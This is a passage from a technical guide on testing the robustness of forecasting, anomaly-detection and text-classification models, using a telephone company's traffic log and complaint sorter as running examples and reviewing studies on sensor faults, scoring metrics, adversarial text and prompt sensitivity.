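| Delayed labels | The final traffic totals arrive two days late | Withhold the most recent true values |
| Seasonal change | Traffic moves to the coast in August | Test on a season missing from the training data |
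| Regime change | An unlimited tariff permanently raises evening traffic | Test on real data from after the change |

Gaps, stuck meters and clock errors damage only the record of the traffic, so the tester can keep the original correct answers, as with damaged tables. A new season or tariff also changes the correct answers, so the tester needs real data from such a period.

Delayed labels mostly affect what the company knows at a given time. It can't score a 24-hour forecast until a day later, and in drug manufacturing the true value may come from a slow laboratory test. If the forecaster uses recent totals as inputs, the test must leave out any that would not have arrived before the forecast was made.

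### Impossible series

A tester can easily create a series that no network could produce, even if every value is normal. Suppose the hourly readings have a standard deviation of 100 gigabytes and a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next. The typical change between neighbouring hours is then 100 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 45 gigabytes. Shuffling the readings raises it to about 141 gigabytes. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 50 gigabytes to each original reading raises it to about 84 gigabytes.

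Independent noise imitates a noisy meter fairly well, but testing with it can make a forecaster look more robust to other faults than it is. In a 24-hour average, independent errors of 50 gigabytes mostly cancel out, leaving an error of about 10. If a meter reads 50 gigabytes too high all day, the average is wrong by the full 50. A forecaster that relies on daily averages could therefore pass the noise test but fail when a meter drifts.

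In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to tests based on random noise and random gaps. Real faults begin, peak and fade, and can spread from one sensor to others. Gaps also tend to occur when a system is under stress. When one of the telephone company's masts fails, its traffic moves to neighbouring masts. If a tester sets one mast's traffic to zero but leaves its neighbours unchanged, the test simulates a broken meter instead of a failed mast.

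### The Industrial AI Robustness Card

The *Industrial AI Robustness Card* provides a template that developers fill in for one model and a procedure for producing the evidence. The procedure has five main steps.

The developer defines the operating conditions by recording the sites, equipment, operating modes and ranges for which the model should work. The range can be a pair of limits for each sensor or an estimate of where the training data lies. For the traffic log, the company should set limits for each hour of the week, because a reading of 500 gigabytes may be ordinary at nine in the evening but alarming at four in the morning.

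Under the card, the developer builds a catalogue of scenarios, preferably from real cases such as particular machines or production batches, and can add simulated faults where real near-failures are scarce. The developer then measures how far each scenario lies from the training data, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When applied to single readings, this test ignores their order, so it would find no difference between a log and a completely shuffled copy. The company should therefore also compare hour-to-hour changes.

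The test adds increasingly severe faults to the data. For example, the company might remove 1, 3, 6, 12 and then 24 hours of the log. At each level, the developer calculates every performance measure and checks whether the model's uncertainty estimates are still accurate.

**The developer plots performance against severity.** The curve may show that the forecaster copes with gaps of up to three hours and fails at six. Testing only the most severe level can be misleading, because error doesn't always rise with severity. In *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026), the error of the forecaster Informer peaked at a moderate noise level and then fell, while Crossformer's error kept falling as noise increased. The developer uses the curves to find the weakest scenarios and decide whether to fix them, watch for them or accept the risk.

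After release, the company compares incoming data with the operating conditions and repeats the tests for each new version of the model. The card doesn't specify how often to check or what should trigger retraining. Because true values arrive late, the company needs to check inputs immediately and measure forecast errors once those values are available.

The card's worked example is a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity that is slow or expensive to measure. It forecasts the penicillin concentration in a fermentation tank, so that a factory would need fewer laboratory tests. The model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series step by step and carries a memory forward. It uses 90 time steps to forecast the next 30. The developers tested it under sensor noise, missing channels and injected faults. They found that organising the data and scenarios was most of the work, and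 that they could then generate the card automatically.

Both the fermentation and the faults were simulated. The scenarios left out long periods of fouling (the build-up of deposits on equipment), rare mechanical faults and disturbances in the material fed into the tank. Nobody used the model to control a process. The example shows that a team can complete the card, but gives no evidence that a model with a good card will be robust in a real factory. The card's developers also warn that the card alone is not enough for a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

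### Measuring forecasts

An error of 30 gigabytes is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the traffic is to predict. A scaled error compares the model with a simple forecast:

scaled error = model's mean absolute error ÷ simple forecast's mean absolute error

The simple forecast for the traffic log could repeat the reading from the same hour a day earlier. If that forecast's error on the training data is 50 gigabytes, the model's error of 30 gives a scaled error of 30/50 = 0.6. If a fault raises the model's error to 60, the scaled error is 1.2, so the model does worse than the simple forecast did on clean data. The tester should keep the 50 fixed, because recalculating it on the damaged log would raise the denominator too and understate the fault's effect.

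Many studies use the mean squared error (MSE) instead. Squaring gives large mistakes much more weight, so a few extreme cases can dominate the average.

A forecast may also come with an interval, such as "between 400 and 600 gigabytes". Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside their intervals, and should be about 90 per cent for a 90 per cent interval. Width measures how informative the intervals are, and narrower intervals are more informative. If a gap in the log cuts coverage from 90 to 70 per cent while the width stays the same, the intervals now understate the uncertainty. If the width doubles and coverage stays at 90 per cent, the forecast is less useful but its stated uncertainty is still right.

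The interval score combines coverage and width:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the actual value misses the interval

For a 90 per cent interval, α is 0.1, so each gigabyte outside the interval adds 20 to the score, and lower scores are better. If traffic reaches 620, the interval from 400 to 600 scores 200 + 20 × 20 = 600, while the wider interval from 350 to 650 scores 300. In an ordinary hour, when traffic stays inside both intervals, the narrower one scores better, with 200 against 300. The card suggests the weighted interval score, which combines intervals of several levels with the error of the central forecast.

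Average coverage can hide a run of misses. A forecaster with 90 per cent coverage over a week may be wrong for most of every evening peak, when the company most needs accurate forecasts. Testers should report coverage by time of day and separately for the hours after a fault.

### Sensor faults in forecasting

*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine types of model on six datasets from electricity and water systems. The models forecast 30 time steps from the previous 90. The researchers applied each of ten faults to a tenth of the sensors: a constant offset, a fading signal, noise, a flat sensor, missing data, faster sampling, slower sampling, a spike, and, for sensors with discrete states, an invalid value and flickering between valid values.

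Each fault had a severity s from 0 (no change) to 1 (the strongest realistic level). At each severity, the researchers calculated

relative performance = error on clean data ÷ error on disturbed data

If a fault doubles the error, the relative performance is 0.5. They averaged this over all severities to get a score for each fault, then multiplied the scores:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × R₁₀

Multiplication ensures that a complete failure under one fault ruins the total. The table shows averages over the six datasets.

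| Model | Type | Error on clean test data (MSE) | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | Linear | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Informer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Transformer | Attention | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RIMs | Modular recurrent | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| MLP | Plain neural network | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| TCN | Convolutional | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GRU | Recurrent | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| LSTM | Recurrent | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Mamba | State-space | 0.72 | 0.52 |

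DLinear was the most accurate model and the least robust. The recurrent models, which read the series one step at a time, were the most robust, perhaps because they emphasise recent readings, so earlier faults affect them less. The ranking is uncertain because each model's robustness score varied widely between datasets, with standard deviations from 0.25 to 0.38. Windmann and colleagues describe Mamba as poor in both accuracy and robustness, although its robustness score was the fourth highest of the nine.

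The score doesn't show which model to use during a fault, because that depends on the separate results for each fault. If DLinear's losses were spread evenly over the ten faults, its relative performance under each would be about 0.88, and its error would rise from 0.26 to about 0.29, still far below the LSTM's error of 0.50 on clean data. If a single fault caused all the loss, DLinear's error under that fault would be about 0.94. These figures are rough because they treat averages over six datasets as one dataset. Missing data did the most harm overall, and the recurrent models and Mamba were more robust to it than the others.

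The total also depends on the number of faults tested. A model that scores 0.95 on every fault gets a total of 0.77 with five faults and 0.60 with ten, so testers can only compare totals from the same set of faults.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single score with three numbers: the error on clean data, the error under the fault that harms the model most, and the ratio between them. Its tool, SensorFault-Bench, tests models against eight sensor faults. At full strength, noise has the same standard deviation as the sensor's readings, a spike is 7.5 standard deviations high, and a gap covers half the input window.

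The best model often depends on whether models are ranked by clean error, error under the worst fault, or the ratio of the two. On data from 862 road sensors around San Francisco, a simple forecast that repeated the previous day had an error of 1.27 on clean data and 1.54 under its worst fault. Its ratio was only 1.21, but its forecasts were already poor on clean data. PatchTST, a transformer that reads the series in short segments, had the lowest clean error (0.45) and the second-highest ratio. On data from an electricity transformer, a different model was best on each measure.

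The most harmful fault depended partly on what the models had to forecast. When they forecast every channel, gaps and stuck sensors usually did the most damage. When they forecast only the oil temperature, with the same transformer data and 96-hour horizon, noise and other faults in the values became the most harmful for all seven models. A telephone company that forecasts each mast separately may therefore have a different weak point from one that forecasts a single total, even if both use the same log.

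None of the seven remedies in the study worked in every case. Adversarial training made models less sensitive to faults on the two datasets with a single target, but more sensitive on the road data. RevIN, which rescales each input window by its own average and spread, reduced error on clean inputs for the transformer data and the road data, but increased the ratio on all four datasets.

Windmann and colleagues tested one fault at a time and chose the strengths to make datasets comparable, not to match how often such faults occur. Their tests can reveal a weakness, but a good result covers only the tested faults. The researchers recommend also checking the model against recorded faults from the system where it will run. The telephone company would need to search old repair tickets and find the hours they refer to.

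### Pretrained forecasters and changes of regime

Most tests from 2025 and 2026 don't show that pretrained forecasters are more robust, even though they have been trained on many more series than the company owns. On two of the four datasets in SensorFault-Bench, the pretrained model Chronos-2 forecast clean data no better than repeating the last value. On the other two, it had the largest ratio of error on faulty data to error on clean data.

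*EIDOS* (2026) introduces a pretrained model of the same name and compares it with Chronos-2 under noise, using a score for the whole predicted distribution (lower is better). Chronos-2 scored better on clean inputs, but its score worsened faster as noise increased. At the highest noise level, 0.8 standard deviations, EIDOS scored better than Chronos-2, although its own score had worsened from 0.55 to 0.72.

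A newer version of a model can be more fragile than the old one. *Breaking feature collapse in self-supervised time series encoders* (2026) tested models that turn a series into a numerical summary for classification. With five labelled examples per class and mild noise, the newer OTISv2 lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy, while an older version lost 0.1. Three of the 23 datasets accounted for 85 per cent of the extra relative loss, so a company can learn more from results on data like its own than from the average.

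Zhao and colleagues ran a larger test, with 21 forecasters, six datasets and four types of fault:

- a shock with distorted timing
- a break in the normal relation between channels
- an apparent change of regime, with gaps around the transition
- a fault that spreads from one sensor to others

Each fault was placed where it should matter most to the forecast. Timing shocks and broken relations raised the median error of every model by 18 per cent or less. The apparent regime change raised median error by 9 per cent for an LSTM, 27,000 per cent for a forecast that repeats the last value, and 87,000 per cent for the pretrained model TimesFM. Faults that spread also caused very large errors.

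These figures should be read with caution because the researchers changed only the input and kept the original future as the correct answer. If the traffic log shows evening traffic doubling, a forecaster should ignore the change when a meter is faulty but follow it when the cause is a new tariff. The history may look the same in both cases, but only a forecaster that ignores the change scores well on this test. The LSTM's steadiness may partly reflect a weak response to its input, since it ranked only 14th of 21 on clean data.

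The injected changes were also very large. Averaged over the four fault types, the squared error of the last-value forecast rose from 1.2 to 129.5. If the readings are in standard deviations, as is usual for these datasets, the forecast typically missed by about 11 standard deviations. A basic range check would catch many such inputs before they reached a model.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models were the most accurate on clean data and the most fragile. Their results clearly show the fragility, even when it is measured as an absolute rise in error, but they support the claim about accuracy less clearly. By squared error on clean data, TimesFM came second, Chronos 11th and Moirai 13th.

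A test of real regime change has to change the values being forecast as well as the inputs. The company can take the date of a past tariff launch, run the forecaster through the following weeks, and count the days until its error returns to roughly the earlier level. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues for separating temporary events from lasting changes, because otherwise a tester can't distinguish a model that recovers after a shock from one that never adjusts to new conditions. The company should use every launch in its records, because each launch is only one case, however many hours of data follow it.

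The telephone company may also know about a change before the forecaster can detect it. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that giving pretrained models information about when a change occurred improved their forecasts without retraining. The forecasts were of infectious disease and of financial volatility around US Federal Reserve announcements. The telephone company knows its own launch dates, so it should test the forecaster with and without them.

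It is often unclear what counts as a shift for a pretrained model. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the training collections are so large and varied that their distribution is hard to define. The company can avoid this problem by describing the change in its own traffic without referring to the model's training data.

### Small shifts in time and deliberate attacks

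An attack test needs a limit on how far a series may change. The usual method compares two series point by point, which can give strange results when a pattern moves slightly in time. Take a short series with one peak:

- original: 0, 0, 5, 0, 0
- peak one step later: 0, 0, 0, 5, 0
- no peak: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The straight-line distance from the original series to the shifted one is √(25 + 25), or about 7.1, while the distance from the original to the series with no peak is 5. By this measure, deleting the peak is a smaller change than delaying it by one step.

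Dynamic time warping allows one point to match several neighbouring points in the other series. It fills in a grid of costs, where C(i, j) is the lowest cost of matching the first i points of one series with the first j points of the other:

C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i − 1, j), C(i, j − 1), C(i − 1, j − 1)}

Here d is the difference between two points. The two peaks can now match each other, so the distance between the original and the shifted series is zero, while the distance to the flat series is still 5.

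Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, use dynamic time warping to attack classifiers. They argue that a point-by-point limit can admit series that truly belong to a different class. Adversarial training on those series with the old label would teach the model mistakes. In their examples, series from the same class formed clearer groups under time warping.

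But they also prove that, for the same numerical limit, time warping allows every change that the point-by-point measure allows, and more. Switching measures without lowering the limit therefore can't remove any of the mislabelled series, but it does add attacks that the older tests miss. The tester still has to choose a limit small enough to preserve the label, and check some of the altered series by eye.

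Whether a shift in time preserves the label depends on the task. A doctor who classifies a heartbeat by its shape gives it the same label if it starts a fraction of a second later. For the traffic forecaster, a one-hour shift in the evening peak may be the clock error that the company wants to find, and a measure that sets the distance between the original and shifted series to zero would hide it.

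Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six pretrained forecasters, including TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai. They limited both the share of time steps that the attacker could change and the size of each change:

number of changed steps ≤ r × L, and each change ≤ ε

where L is the length of the input and r is the allowed share. With r = 0.05, an attacker could alter 8 of the 168 hours in a week. By default the researchers changed the last steps before the forecast, because these had the most influence. Some attacks only tried to increase the error. Others steered the forecast towards a chosen result, such as a reversed trend or a gradual drift. The attacker either knew the whole model or could only send it inputs and observe the forecasts.

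Small changes produced large and controllable effects, and the weaknesses were consistent across the models. The researchers scaled the limit ε by the variance of the input, which is in squared units. Unless the series is already standardised, switching the log from gigabytes to megabytes would multiply the readings by a thousand and the limit by a million. Anyone reusing the method would do better to scale by the standard deviation, which keeps the limit in proportion to the readings.

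Someone would need access to the meters or the log to attack the telephone company's forecaster. Testing against such attacks matters more if outsiders supply the data or if someone could profit from a wrong forecast.

### Scoring alarms

The company might also run a model that watches the traffic log and raises an alarm when something is wrong. An outage can last many hours, and engineers mainly want to know whether the detector noticed it, how soon, and how often it bothered them for nothing. Three measures answer these questions:

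- Event-level detection is the share of real events during which the detector raised at least one alarm.
- Delay is the time from the start of an event to the first alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per week. The tester should also count their total hours, because a detector that never switches off raises only one alarm.

Researchers have often used a single score instead, the F1 score. With TP as the number of correctly flagged hours, FP as the number of falsely flagged hours and FN as the number of missed hours,

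F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Many studies first apply point adjustment, which counts a whole event as correctly flagged if the detector flags any hour of it. The reasoning, as *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, is that one alert may be enough for people to react in time. But the adjustment also gives full credit to a detector that flags a single hour of the event by chance.

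A 30-hour log might contain an outage from hour 11 to hour 20. One detector raises three alarms at random. Another starts its alarm an hour into the outage and stops it three hours after the outage ends.

| | Random detector | Useful detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hours flagged | 3, 17 and 26 | 12 to 23 |
| Delay | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| Falsely flagged hours | 2 | 3 |
| Ordinary F1 | 2/13 = 0.15 | 18/22 = 0.82 |
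| Point-adjusted F1 | 20/22 = 0.91 | 20/23 = 0.87 |

After adjustment, the random detector has the highest score. Three random alarms have a 72 per cent chance of hitting this outage at least once, so its result is not unusual. Random alarms are more likely to hit a longer event, and a single hit on it also earns more credit.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores could look as good as the best published detectors under point adjustment, and that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without point adjustment. Testers should therefore always compare a detector with both random scores and an untrained model.

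Their remedy, PA%K, adjusts an event only if the detector has flagged at least K per cent of it. With K = 20, the random detector above flags too little of the outage, so its score stays at 0.15. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) reviews other remedies. One counts an event only if an alarm comes within its first few time steps. Another gives credit only for the part of the event after the first correct alarm, which would give the random detector 0.50 and the useful one 0.82.

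The review recommends the composite F-score when any warning during an event is enough. This score combines the share of events detected with the share of flagged hours that were correct. The two detectors get 0.50 and 0.86. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still reports point adjustment as one of three widely adopted measures, alongside a version of PA%K averaged over all values of K.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether the replacements also reward random alarms. On 250 series with one anomaly each, Lyu compared random and other uninformative detectors with the best of six established methods, and counted how often the uninformative ones reached 90 per cent of that method's score. A single random attempt rarely reached that level, but researchers often run a method several times and report the best result, so Lyu repeated the comparison with the best of up to 41 attempts.

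| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to an event | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| PA%K with K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |

VUS-ROC and VUS-PR both allow some timing error and average over many alarm thresholds. VUS-ROC measures how well the detector ranks anomalous points above normal ones. With one short event per series, a random ranking can easily score well by chance, and the best of many random rankings will have an impressive score. VUS-PR depends on the share of alarms that are correct. For random alarms this stays close to the share of anomalous points, typically 0.34 per cent in these series, so picking the best of many attempts raises the score little.

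The six reference methods were fairly simple, and stronger ones would have been harder for random alarms to match. The difference between the measures also appeared on other datasets, with one exception when there were many attempts. Lyu recommends measures based on precision and recall, such as VUS-PR, and asks researchers to report either a single run or the number of attempts.

To test robustness, the company would run its detector on clean and damaged copies of the log and compare detection, delay and false alarms. It first has to decide whether a stuck meter counts as an event. If engineers want to be alerted to broken meters, an alarm during that fault is correct, and counting it as false would wrongly lower the detector's score.

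## Testing models on text

A tester who raises a meter reading by 1 per cent knows that the change is small, but text has no comparable measure of the size of a change. Readers can easily correct "biling" to "billing", but changing one letter can also turn "now" into "not" and alter the meaning of a sentence. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two images can look identical to a person even when a model classifies them differently, whereas two different texts are never completely indistinguishable.

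Testers of text therefore rely on label preservation, the condition that a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. For the telephone company's complaint sorter, the correct answer is a department, and it depends very little on the size of the change:

| Complaint | Changed version | Size of change | Correct department |
|---|---|---|---|
| My bill is wrong | My bil is wrong | One letter | Still billing |
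| I have now paid my bill | I have not paid my bill | One letter | Still billing |
| I want to cancel my contract | I want to renew my contract | One word | Sales instead of cancellations |
| My bill is wrong | You charged me twice for June | Every word | Still billing |

Changing "now" to "not" reverses the complaint's meaning, but it still belongs with billing. If the company used the same messages to decide who gets a payment reminder, the change would alter the correct label. The correct label can also change when the meaning stays the same. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies passages as modern or early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" could change the correct label. So the tester has to check the label for the particular task and can't rely on a general measure of sentence similarity.

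A test may also require correct grammar, limit the number of changed characters, or rule out visible signs of tampering. Customers in a hurry make grammatical mistakes, so a test of accidental errors doesn't need correct grammar. In a test of deliberate changes, the text should stay understandable, because a customer who rewrites a complaint to reach the fastest desk still needs the person at that desk to understand it.

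### From characters to documents

**Characters.** *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes five misspellings made by the attack program TextBugger. It inserts a space into a word, deletes a character, swaps two characters, or replaces a character with a neighbour on the keyboard or with a lookalike, such as a zero for an "o". Customers make most of these mistakes by accident, but hardly anyone types a zero for an "o" unless they want to get past a filter. The tester should leave digits alone, because a reader can repair a misspelt word but can't tell that €14 should have been €41. As with tables, the test should include any automatic cleaning, such as a spelling checker.

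**Words.** The usual perturbation replaces a word with a synonym. Programs often find synonyms by representing each word as a list of numbers and picking words with similar lists. Words that appear in similar sentences get similar lists, even if they are opposites like "cancel" and "renew", so a swap can reverse the meaning. For a model that routes complaints, swapping names of people or phone models is usually safer, because these rarely affect which department should get the complaint.

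At the sentence level, testers can paraphrase a complaint, reorder its sentences, or add a greeting, a link or an irrelevant remark. They need to choose additions that don't change the correct label. "I have been a customer for ten years" is harmless, but "I am thinking of leaving" may turn a billing complaint into one for the cancellations department.

**Dialect and mixed languages.** The tester first has to decide what belongs to the intended domain. In its speech examples, ISO counts words borrowed from English as part of German, even though they are unusual. By the same reasoning, a sorter for German complaints should handle "Router" and "Roaming". A complaint that switches to Turkish halfway through is in the domain only if the company has decided to handle such messages. Swapping in words from a dictionary tends to produce sentences that no bilingual person would write, so it is better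 to ask speakers to write each complaint in both forms. If the same person writes both versions, differences in dialect are less likely to be confused with differences in personal style.

Real complaints arrive with signatures, stray line breaks and quoted emails, which can mislead a model that sorts them by topic. A customer might report a dead phone line by replying to an old message about an unpaid bill, so that "bill" appears six times and "line" once. If the software cuts off long inputs and the quoted message comes first, the model may never receive the complaint. A test that uses only cleaned text would miss both problems.

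These forms of damage often occur together. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model, Qwen3 8B, with pairs of perturbations. Some pairs reduced its accuracy by about 45 per cent, far more than either perturbation did alone. The order of the perturbations also mattered.

### CheckList

ISO took its text examples from CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering. Its tests set one of three expectations:

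- In an invariance test, the output should stay the same. The department should not change when the tester changes the customer's name.
- In a directional test, the output should move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "I want to leave" should not lower the sorter's score for cancellations.
- In a minimum functionality test, the model should get simple cases right. "You charged me twice" should go to billing.

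Only the minimum functionality tests need cases labelled with the correct answer. Templates make it easy to produce many cases. A sentence such as "I don't like the food" becomes a pattern with slots for the negation, the verb and the noun, and a program fills the slots with every combination of the chosen words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that rated texts as positive, negative or neutral. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained for the same task on film reviews. In the invariance tests, they counted a failure only if the rating changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The table gives the failure rates as percentages.

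| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random link or username | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase, which should not raise the score | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Simple negation ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
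| Negation at the end ("…but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

These results date from 2019 and 2020 and do not measure current services, but they show that an ordinary score can miss a specific weakness. BERT was 91.5 per cent accurate on the film reviews that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8 per cent of the cases with the negation at the end.

CheckList also helped people find bugs. In an experiment with 18 participants, those working without help found an average of 2.2 serious bugs in two hours. Those given CheckList's list of language abilities found 5.5, and those who also had its templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit came from the list, which is free to reuse.

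A failure rate from templates does not estimate how many real complaints the model will misclassify. If few customers put a negation at the end of a sentence, a 90 per cent failure rate on such sentences may cause little harm. A thousand sentences from one template also provide much less evidence than a thousand separate complaints. The CheckList examples are public, and a newer model may have been pretrained on them, so the company should write its own.

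### Checking the altered sentences

Many attack programs replace words with supposed synonyms until the model changes its answer. Morris and colleagues examined two of them, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling", "romantic" with "sappy" and "ride" with "motorbike". The model's rating changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new rating.

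The researchers asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 the researchers considered acceptable. Grammar-checking software found new errors in 38 per cent of the altered texts.

Researchers tightened TextFooler's limits on similarity and grammar until people rated the preservation of meaning at about 4 out of 5. The share of successful attacks fell from 85–95 per cent to 5–15 per cent, depending on the dataset. Much of the original success therefore seems to have come from sentences that changed the meaning or broke the grammar. But strict limits also exclude valid rewordings, such as "You charged me twice for June" in place of "My bill is wrong". The low success rate shows that the models resisted close synonyms, but not that they would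 resist every valid rewording.

A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 people to judge sentences altered by nine attacks. The participants gave 71.9 per cent of the altered texts the original label. The paper concludes that people would put the other 28 per cent in a different class, but the participants also mislabelled 11 per cent of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. The share of altered texts given the original label ranged from 87.5 per cent for the best attack to 55.4 per cent for the worst two, where guessing would have given about 50 per cent.

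People also judged that 40.6 per cent of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, while software found errors in only 17.7 per cent. Morris and colleagues recommend software for checking grammar, but this difference suggests it misses many errors that readers notice. All the texts in the larger study were short English reviews, so the figures may not apply to long complaints or other languages.

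The most alarming figure comes from *Adversarial GLUE*. Wang and colleagues state that around 90 per cent of automatically generated attacks change the meaning or mislead people. That overstates what people found, because automatic filters removed most of the sentences before anyone read them. For every 1,000 successful word-level attacks on film reviews, the steps were roughly as follows:

| Step | Removed | Left |
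|---|---|---|
| Discard attacks that did not also fool the other models | 615 | 385 |
| Discard attacks that changed more than 15 per cent of the words | 160 | 225 |
| Discard sentences on which fewer than four of five people agreed | 81 | 144 |
| Discard sentences that people gave a different label | 39 | 105 |

An attack that fools only one model can still be a valid sentence. People rejected 120 of the 225 sentences they saw, or just over half. The paper reports that, across all tasks, about 30–40 per cent of the sentences shown to people failed because people disagreed about them, and another 20–30 per cent failed because the label had changed.

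Random perturbations are much less likely to change the answer to a question. Romanou and colleagues added typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes to test questions, and had a language model check samples of each kind of change. Three experts also checked the kinds most likely to alter the answer. The information needed to answer was still there in 99.8 per cent of the cases judged.

The difference arises because an attack program keeps any change that alters the model's answer. If a change alters the *correct* answer, a good model will change its answer too, and the program will record a success. The search therefore collects invalid sentences. *Double Perturbation* (2021) found a similar pattern with synonym swaps. Human judges said the swaps preserved the sentiment of 85 per cent of original sentences, but only 71 per cent of the sentences a search had picked out as vulnerable.

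Attacks written by people also need checks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people fooled a classifier in about half of their attempts, but their sentences were only about as natural as the machine-made ones.

### How invalid cases distort a score

Suppose the telephone company tests two sorting models on 1,000 altered complaints. In 200 of them, the alteration has changed the correct department without the tester noticing. Model A usually updates its answer correctly when the meaning changes, while model B tends to keep its old answer.

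| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures among the 800 valid cases | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Right answers counted as failures among the 200 invalid cases | 180 | 20 |
| Reported failure rate | 22% | 10% |

Model A is twice as reliable on the valid cases, but its reported failure rate is more than twice as high. Wang and colleagues warn that unreliable labels make models look less robust than they are. The example shows that such labels can also rank models in the wrong order, because the penalty is greatest for the model that follows the text most closely.

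To prevent this, the company can give a sample of altered complaints to people who know the departments but haven't seen the originals. At least two people should label each complaint, and they should also label some unaltered ones, since even the originals can be ambiguous. The tester can then remove the invalid cases and report how many there were. If 10 cases in a random sample of 200 are invalid, the share in the full set is probably between 2 and 8 per cent. That may be tolerable if the models' scores differ by 20 points, but not if they differ by two.

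### Language models and their prompts

A large language model receives a prompt, which contains an instruction, the text to process and sometimes a few solved examples. The instruction adds another source of variation, because the company can word it in many ways for the same complaint. The model's sensitivity to the wording of complaints matters every day, since the company can't control how customers write. The company writes the instruction itself and can keep it fixed, so sensitivity to the instruction matters mainly when it compares models or switches to a new one.

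Early measurements of sensitivity to the instruction's format were startling. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only such things as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and the text. They measured the spread:

spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

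Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When LLaMA-2-13B and the larger LLaMA-2-70B differed by at least two points under one format, there was a 14 per cent chance that another format would reverse the result by at least as much.

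Rewording the instruction had similar effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many tests accept only answers in an expected form, or compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. A model that words a correct answer differently is then marked wrong. The team tried 12 instructions on seven models and scored the answers both by rigid rules and with another language model.

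Rigid scoring clearly produced most of the variation in the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions. Accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart, so the real figure is probably 1.7.

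But the same study contains evidence that some sensitivity is real. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the average rank correlation between instructions rose from 0.15 to only 0.50 when the judge scored the same four models. (A correlation of 1 would mean that every instruction gave the same ranking.) People also checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 instructions. In 27 per cent of cases, at least one instruction changed whether the answer was right, which a stable average can hide.

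*Brittlebench* tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, although newer models have since overtaken both. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful perturbation in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typing errors and other damage to words | Extra symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Added context, such as emotional phrases | Paraphrases |
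|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

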